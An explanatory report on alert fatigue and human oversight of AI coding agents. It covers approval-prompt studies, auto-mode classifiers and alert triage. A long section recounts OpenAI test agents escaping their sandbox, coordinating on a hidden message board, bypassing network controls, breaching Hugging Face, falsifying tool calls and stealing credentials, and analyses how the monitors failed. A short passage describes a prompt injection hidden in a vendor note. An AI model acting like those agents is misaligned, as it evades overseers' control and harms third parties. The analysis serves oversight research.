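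These numbers measure different things. An alert about an old version of Java can be correct and still require no action. "Ignored" might mean that nobody opened the alert, that an analyst opened and dismissed it, or that it was one of a thousand repeats. Testing for the cry wolf effect requires the share of true, important alerts that people ignored, and none of these figures measures that.

Surveys of staff can't show whether false alarms make people ignore true ones. In a 2022 report on cloud security covered by Security Magazine, 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Cyjax quotes the same percentage for ignored alerts, but the figure in the report measures respondents' beliefs about why colleagues leave.

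### When people respond less

People tend to respond more slowly when many alarms are false, each one takes effort to check, and they have another task to do. This is the best-supported part of the cry wolf effect, because Dixon and colleagues varied the alarm's error rates while keeping the tasks the same. There is weaker evidence that people dismiss true alarms without checking them. They seem most likely to do so when an alarm comes with no explanation, or when the same alarm has been harmless many times.

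People can keep responding to alarms despite many false ones if they can see the danger for themselves, as the controllers could. They may also keep responding if they can check an alarm quickly or would be blamed for missing a real one, although blame can lead them to escalate too many. Rare dangers are a separate problem, which removing false alarms only partly solves.

The retailer's engineer is in a worse position than a controller. She usually learns about an agent's action from the alert, checking it takes minutes, and most of what she checks is harmless. To find out how this affects her, the company should measure both how many true alerts she recognises and how quickly she responds to them. Dixon's students with many false alarms would have done well on recognition but badly on speed, and an agent that keeps running can do a lot of damage during the delay.

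## How well do people catch dangerous agent actions?

In the hypothetical retailer example, the engineer recognises three-quarters of the true alerts she receives. The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

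Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands may look harmless to both people and software. A company that puts a human reviewer behind a classifier may therefore gain less than the reviewer's overall catch rate suggests.

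Each of those six extra catches would also require people to answer about 5,300 prompts, if sessions averaged 30 prompts, which is a guess. At five seconds per prompt, that is more than seven hours of work per catch. It could still be worthwhile if each catch saved a live database.

The experiment measured only how people and the classifier handled dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rate for either. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they would be poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones (d′ of about 0.8) and strongly inclined to approve (criterion c of about 1.5). These measures don't show whether testers misjudged the dangerous commands they approved or never read them.

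With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear who the figure applies to, because the participants are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text but as developers in the chart caption that Willison reproduces. Anthropic also doesn't list the commands, describing them only as "clearly dangerous".

The classifier's 89% also depends on which commands were tested. When Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, it missed 81% of dangerous actions. A command unrelated to the user's request should be much easier for the classifier to reject.

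Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Willison accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep an agent safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that auto mode had stopped every attack using hidden instructions.

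### Did the testers get tired?

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognise.

The lower catch rate late in a session could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 29% of dangerous commands, and the other half are quick and catch 5%. Early in a session, the average is 17%. If the careful testers read too slowly to reach 50 prompts, only the quick ones remain, and the average drops to 5% even though nobody's attention has changed.

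People with long sessions could also differ in other ways, such as giving the agent larger tasks or trusting it more. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position of the dangerous command. To separate fatigue from these differences, researchers could have everyone answer the same number of prompts and put the dangerous one at a random position.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only about 4% of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had performed as well as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and missed 874 instead of 910. Turan's simulation assumed that even an exhausted reviewer would catch 20% of dangerous actions, more than the roughly 17% these testers caught when fresh.

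However, a tester who is fresh at the start of a session may still habitually approve prompts after months of using similar tools, so the 17% could include the effects of earlier prompts. To measure those effects, Anthropic would need to compare experienced users with people who had rarely seen a prompt.

### What people expected

The testers had little reason to expect a dangerous command. They saw one each, among what were presumably routine requests, and people tend to miss targets that they rarely see. People caught far more in two other studies, where dangerous or unwanted actions were common:

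| Study | Participants | Share of prompts that were dangerous or unwanted | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's simulated day | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Scale X's game | Players in over 40,000 plays | About 34% | About two-thirds |

The second study, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. One group approved or refused every action. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. This group blocked about 60% of those and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

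Some of the seven actions were mild. Participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but let it post publicly that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Someone who approved the phone call may have wanted the agent to make it, so the study doesn't measure how well people catch dangers in the same sense as Anthropic's study does.

Players in the game looked for threats among an agent's commands and missed about one in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that misses rose late in a session there too. Players also often blocked safe commands. For example, 59% refused to let the agent use a company's internal source for software packages, and 45% refused to let it delete old build files. People who are looking for danger seem to catch more of it partly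 because they refuse more commands overall, including safe ones.

These studies differ in their participants, their commands and how clearly the prompts explained the commands, so it's uncertain whether expectation explains the whole gap. Anthropic could test the effect of expectation by repeating its experiment and warning half of the testers that one command would be dangerous.

Receiving fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants stricter. Another group first wrote rules that set four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw. But 56 of their prompts were for actions they had earlier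 said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of these.

### What people could know

An approval prompt may not give the user enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports falling into both groups. In one case, the agent asked to run a project's setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever the script contains, and the user couldn't tell from the prompt what that was.

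The danger of a command can also depend on how the user's computer is set up. scalex.dev gives the example of a command that reads a settings file where some programmers store passwords and keys. An agent that runs it on their computers sees those passwords and keys. The command is much less risky for programmers who keep their keys elsewhere.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people understand an agent mainly through what they can watch and review, such as its output and changes to files. People are less sure about its decisions, use of data and other background activity. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

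People are much more likely to catch a problem when there is a visible sign of it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed hidden defects but readily noticed when the agent's code visibly failed its checks. One person in the preliminary interviews said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A dangerous command in an approval prompt comes with no such sign, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

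People may do even worse when the agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Participants had to judge the agent's work as a whole, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 13.6%.

Lack of knowledge explains Anthropic's own result less well, since its commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous. If the testers missed those mostly because they weren't reading, users might catch even fewer of the obscure dangerous commands that agents issue in real work.

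### What people had to lose

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command wiped the test environment. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more closely. But knowing about the evaluation might have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic's results don't show which effect was larger.

Higher stakes may not make people much more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

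The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

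Only 21% of the developers said they often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without checking them carefully, compared with 36% for requests to access the internet and outside tools. The survey data are self-reported and can't show whether the approved actions were dangerous. But they suggest that developers who know about the risks or review code carefully don't reliably apply the same care to approval prompts.

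### How far this applies to alerts

The engineer's catch rate is probably higher than the testers', because a monitor has already flagged each action and she has time to open the trajectory. The security analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study also had time to investigate, and they judged most cases correctly. But nobody has measured the catch rate for alerts about agents under realistic conditions.

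In the experiment, a tester who saw 50 prompts met one dangerous command, or 2%. The alerts from the two-stage classifier in the earlier example also had a precision of 2%. If rarity was the testers' main problem, the engineer would have the same problem.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the share they rejected had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may have asked to do fewer things they disliked. Allow-rules probably don't explain the drop, because they mostly remove routine prompts and should leave a larger share worth rejecting.

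Users reject far more of Claude's plans (39%), perhaps because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and usually arrives before the user gets busy with something else. Users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted.

But the rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions, since a rejection rarely means that the user spotted a danger. The user may simply prefer another design. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. People seem to be better at noticing that an agent is doing the wrong job than that one of its commands is unsafe.

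### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model then graded each session on the severity and authorisation scales described earlier. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

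Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that manual approval was more than twice as likely "to result in" such harm. The data don't establish that manual approval caused the difference, because Anthropic compared users who had chosen their own mode instead of assigning modes at random. The people who switched on auto mode may have had different skills or avoided using it on their most delicate systems.

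The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which can distort it badly. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among those would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands also trigger flags, the rate would be 2.4%. These rates match the published percentages, even though the two modes would be equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions each mode had or how many its systems flagged.

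Many users in the "manual approval" sessions had allow-rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that nobody saw. That harm would reflect the settings more than anyone's judgement. The model that graded the sessions may also have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier about what a user had permitted, which would make auto mode look safer than it was.

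### What experienced users do instead

People also supervise agents by watching them and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. More experienced users interrupted in around 9%.

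Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. That may be right, but interruptions could rise even if people paid no more attention, because users who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to correct it, instead of waiting for the next prompt. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favorable, noting that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. The figures don't show how many of those turns needed an interruption.

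Users' reasons for interrupting Claude don't suggest that they often catch dangerous actions by interrupting. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is stopping a dangerous action, although the list doesn't cover every interruption.

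In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey didn't test whether these developers compensated by watching the agent more closely while it worked.

People also seem to be less involved in harder work. When Anthropic's customers gave tasks to their own agents, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Anthropic says these figures are probably too high, because its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

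Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. A user who checks in every few minutes can redirect an agent that is drifting from its task, but may look too late to stop a command that deletes a database.

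## Why did OpenAI's alerts not stop the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, an alert had led OpenAI's security staff to agents misbehaving in the same kind of test, but the staff let the test continue. OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the times of the main events, so readers can trace who noticed each warning and what they decided.

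The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet.

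According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

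### The warnings in order

This table follows OpenAI's technical report, with METR's account of how the attack ended:

| Signal | Who saw it | What they decided | What it meant in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: an agent uses a message board, and agents get forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI doesn't say | Agents could already communicate and get out of their test environment |
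| 27 June: a security tool flags scanning of the research network | On-call staff | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop | Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before |
| 4–5 July: the package service fails, and an alert follows | Incident responders | They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July | Agents could find new weaknesses, and were back on the internet on 8 July |
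| 11–13 July: agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alert of its own | Hugging Face shut the agents out | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests |
| 19 July: a security tool flags unusual activity involving access permissions | OpenAI's responders | They investigated, and began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later | The attack on Hugging Face was over, but agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems |
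| 20 July: Hugging Face credentials turn up in files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI's responders | They contacted Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym | Both companies had been investigating the same incident |

Axios and Fortune give the same dates, but this adds little confirmation because both were reporting on OpenAI's own document. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert and the decision that followed, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers 16 to 20 July.

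METR couldn't check the decisions either, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope of its investigation. METR's analysis of about 1,300 transcripts supports the dates of the attack, but METR relied on OpenAI's account for the outage and the restart of testing. The second and third columns of the table are therefore based almost entirely on what OpenAI said.

OpenAI's account also leaves it unclear which detections came from alerts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the June warning a second alert, implying that the first was in May, but OpenAI says only that a team "observed" the activity in May. Somebody may have come across it while reading a transcript. For 5 July, the main text of the technical report describes an alert from a monitoring system, but in its timeline, responders noticed unusual activity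 as they restored the service, so people may have found the break-in only because the service had crashed.

### Where each chance was lost

In late May, a team detected both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team reported what it saw, or to whom. The team may have thought it unimportant, or nobody may have been responsible for receiving such reports.

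The 27 June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. On-call staff investigated, traced the activity to the right test, and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. They still advised that the run could continue, mainly because they misjudged the severity.

OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. One plausible explanation is that they mistook the alerts for benign triggers, which are correct alerts about legitimate activity. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an attack might look like a sign that the test was working. But the agents were supposed to attack the software in their tasks, not OpenAI's network.

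The staff also seem to have missed how far the agents had got. OpenAI mentions evidence of the administrator access only when it describes the investigation on 5 July, nine days after agents had gained it. It is less clear whether the staff had the authority to stop the run themselves, since OpenAI says they "advised" that stopping was not required.

The responders clearly had the authority to act on 5 July. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, although CyberScoop points out that they did this only after the service had failed. They then fixed the weaknesses they had found, but didn't treat the break-in as a sign that agents were working together to get out and would probably try again.

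OpenAI failed to connect separate signals. Two groups at the company had already found the agents' message board, one in late May and the other on 27 June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July didn't know about it. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages, but the agents set up a new board soon after testing resumed.

Between 8 and 13 July, the problem was detection. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. On 9 July, network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. The technical report doesn't mention an alert about the blocked attempt. If someone had been alerted, they would have had more than a day to act before the attack began.

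An alert based on a simple count of activity might have caught the message board. METR found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board within three hours of the first message. METR roughly estimated that fewer than 5% of the other entries in that part of the package service looked like normal use. Heavy activity had already crashed the service on 4 July, so OpenAI had a reason to monitor activity levels.

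No alert is reported to have ended the attack. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. By then OpenAI staff had seen agents misuse the package service three times, yet nothing in the technical report suggests that anyone suspected OpenAI's own agents.

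The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself, and took control of one of the machines that ran the package service. One agent also solved a test task at 17:34. OpenAI doesn't explain the five-and-a-half-hour delay. The investigation may have been slow, it may have been unclear who could stop the runs, or there may have been no quick way to do it.

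OpenAI's security team discovered the agents' unusual activity through an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. The alert did not show a link to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection only after its responders found the stolen credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's first public account, which accurately credits OpenAI's team with discovering the activity and Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own systems.

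### Was alert fatigue to blame?

There is no direct evidence that alert fatigue is why the alerts didn't stop the attack. OpenAI, METR and the press accounts don't report how many alerts the on-call staff received, how many were false, or how many came from security tests.

On 27 June, staff investigated the alert and found the source, which doesn't fit the simplest version of alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts without looking at them. Fatigue could still have made them demand too much evidence before stopping a run. If earlier security tests had set off dozens of harmless alerts about network scanning, the staff would have learned to expect them. But fatigue from similar alerts can't explain the decision if this was the first one. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many alerts its security tests produced that month and how many led staff to stop a run.

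Alert fatigue explains the other failures less well. In May and early July, people noticed the problem, but the information didn't reach everyone who needed it. OpenAI reports no alerts during the attack itself that anyone could have ignored. Fewer alerts would not have fixed either problem.

### OpenAI's verdict and its critics

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI comes much closer to admitting a mistake in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

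The Next Web quotes the milder wording, which it calls "careful", and emphasises that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. OpenAI says, more specifically, that one team had seen this and that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board. Those leaders are therefore less likely to have knowingly ignored the danger, but this was still a serious organisational failure.

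Another criticism, from a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (METR's report as posted on the forum LessWrong), is that OpenAI set restrictive terms for access. The commenter wants a neutral body with editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the report notes any important redactions. But the scope OpenAI agreed to left out the decisions about alerts, which an outside investigator would most need to examine here.

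### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to the kind of test that went wrong. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring is now required for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For the newer Astra models, the requirement covers all use with tools. Small classifiers continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing. The investigators read the whole sequence of actions, like the trajectory monitor OpenAI built for an earlier model. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

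OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If the staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can show that it is wrong, whereas in June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Nobody could have shown that the June alert was wrong, because the agents really were scanning the network. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, and the company is still developing its severity levels. It plans to include attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and staff had seen evidence of both by the end of June.

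The time limits would have helped more on 19 July than on 11 July. Had OpenAI taken the full hour after 12:03, it would still have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. On 11 July, agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and were sharing its live credentials by 05:04. A pause an hour after the first theft would have been too late to prevent the sharing, but it could have prevented most of the damage over the next two days. To protect Hugging Face completely, OpenAI would have needed to act on an earlier event, such as an agent reaching the internet.

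OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke in, but it gives no false alarm rate with this claim. It also says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour when it reviewed past runs. If the current monitors include those improvements, catching this incident is a weak test of how well they would catch a different one.

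False alarms could become a serious problem under the new rule. METR says the July experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and one in a thousand set off a false alert of the highest priority, staff would get 20 pages and have half an hour to prove each one false or pause the work. Under that pressure, they might start to dismiss alerts too quickly. Nobody has shown that this kind of fatigue occurred in the July incident, but the new rule could create it. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers a page, but it would not help if staff answer and make the wrong decision.

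OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond to a misbehaving agent, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once. A central process for handling incidents should make it easier to connect separate warnings, but only if teams that notice something odd, as one did in May, report it there.

Much of the new monitoring depends on reading models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

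The agents' reasoning in this incident was often candid, and the records of their actions were in some ways less reliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Those logs may differ from the transcripts METR received, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. A monitor that reads only tool calls would be more vulnerable to this kind of tampering than one that also reads the reasoning.

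The agents could also have warned someone. Some recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join, but METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none did. One agent reasoned that it had no user to notify, and others treated reporting as outside their task. OpenAI could give agents a direct way to contact the on-call staff and train them to use it, though nobody has tested whether that would have produced a warning in July.

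## What reduces the number of alerts without losing the important ones?

OpenAI's new rule gives staff half an hour to disprove a severe alert, which works only if severe alerts are rare. The simplest way to send fewer alerts is to delete triggers that call for no response, as industrial plants do when they rationalise their alarms. A company can also keep a trigger and change when the alert reaches a person, what form it takes, or whether it reaches anyone. Each of these changes can hide a danger, so the company needs ways to check what its overseers no longer see.

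### Urgency tiers

With urgency tiers, events go through different channels depending on how quickly they need attention. A change to a bank account might trigger a page to the engineer, while an order from a new supplier waits in a list until morning. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logs and later checks may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval.

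In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak describes a strict rule for alerts from a personal fleet of agents. The agents may wake Jarmak only for a suspected wrong decision or a question about scope or trust. They record other judgement calls for Jarmak to read in the morning. Jarmak hasn't measured whether this saves attention or whether it lets more defects through.

Sorting alerts into tiers reduces interruptions more than it reduces work. In the earlier example, 40 of the day's 408 alerts had high scores. Sending only those 40 immediately would cut interruptions by 90%, but reading the other 368 would still take 18 hours. On average, 1.3 of those 368 would be dangerous actions that nobody looked at until the next day.

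Surveys cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* argue that severity alone is a poor basis for ranking alerts. It would always put a severe but unlikely danger ahead of a moderate one that is almost certain. A company can check its priority tiers by counting how many serious incidents first appeared as low-tier alerts and measuring how long those alerts waited for review.

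### Grouping repeated alerts

If one fault sets off a thousand similar alerts, software can combine them into one item. Grouping can also reveal a pattern, such as six modest orders totaling $27,000. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites the argument that linking related alerts can expose threats that analysts would miss by investigating each alert alone.

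Closing a group of alerts together is risky because one may differ from the rest. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, assembled a test set in which one rule about encrypted connections produced 273 harmless alerts and three from an attack. An analyst who judged the whole group by one alert picked at random would almost certainly have dismissed the attack.

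Software should group alerts only if they have the same agent, action, target and apparent cause, and it should reopen a closed group when something new appears in it. Reviewers can check whether the grouping is too broad by reading a few random alerts from closed groups.

### Letting the agent try a safer route

As in auto mode, a blocked agent can try another way before anyone gets an alert. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox, and the reviewing model denied seven of them. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

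Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

These figures measure convenience, and neither company reports how many of the alternative routes were harmless. An agent's second attempt can be worse than its first. Anthropic found that after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt, but a monitor that missed it would have produced no alert.

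Blocked attempts to weaken oversight should still produce an alert, as in the purchasing example. For less serious blocked actions, the company can record what the agent did next and have a person read a sample of those records.

### Asking about plans instead of steps

A person can also judge the agent's plan once instead of approving every step. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests they read the plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treats planning with an agent and watching it work as separate kinds of oversight, and a good plan doesn't remove the need to watch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

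*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a sound plan can go wrong. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

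Approving an agent's plan is a safe way to save reviewers' attention only if a monitor compares the agent's later actions with the plan. The agent should have to ask for approval again when it adds a recipient, a system or a kind of data that the plan didn't mention.

### A second model that triages alerts

A second model can investigate each alert and pass on only those that still look dangerous. *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier systems that reportedly reduced analysts' work with few misses. One of them, AACT, learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts that look benign. A system trained this way may also learn the analysts' mistakes.

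Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising a language model's investigation of security alerts. With each, the model had to search the surrounding logs for evidence on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

The models often treated a search that returned nothing as proof of safety. In those cases, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. With one method, the review corrected 16 errors but introduced 79 new ones.

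The researchers then built AIDA, which separates these jobs. One model proposes a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. The third requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because dismissal usually ends the investigation. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other approaches.

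This apparently large improvement comes from a narrow test. The researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts used to test it. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. With hindsight, an analyst could have escalated everything from those two rules and caught 97.8% of the attack alerts, slightly more than AIDA did. Only two alerts involved an attacker gaining extra privileges, so the 3.1% is weak evidence about the most serious kind.

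The triage model's misses add to the monitor's. If the monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and the triage model then misses 3.1% of the rest, the combined miss rate is about 20%. With the best of the five simpler approaches, the combined rate would be about 51%.

Better alerts don't guarantee better decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group had a model handle routine actions, which reduced the prompts from 18 to 10. The model escalated all seven unwanted actions, so their share of the prompts rose from 39% to 70%. This group still approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered all 18 prompts.

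Kale and colleagues, whose work Jarmak summarises, found more encouraging results. At a false alarm rate of 1%, sending people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything. The agents in that test misbehaved covertly in an artificial setting.

### Rotation and shorter shifts

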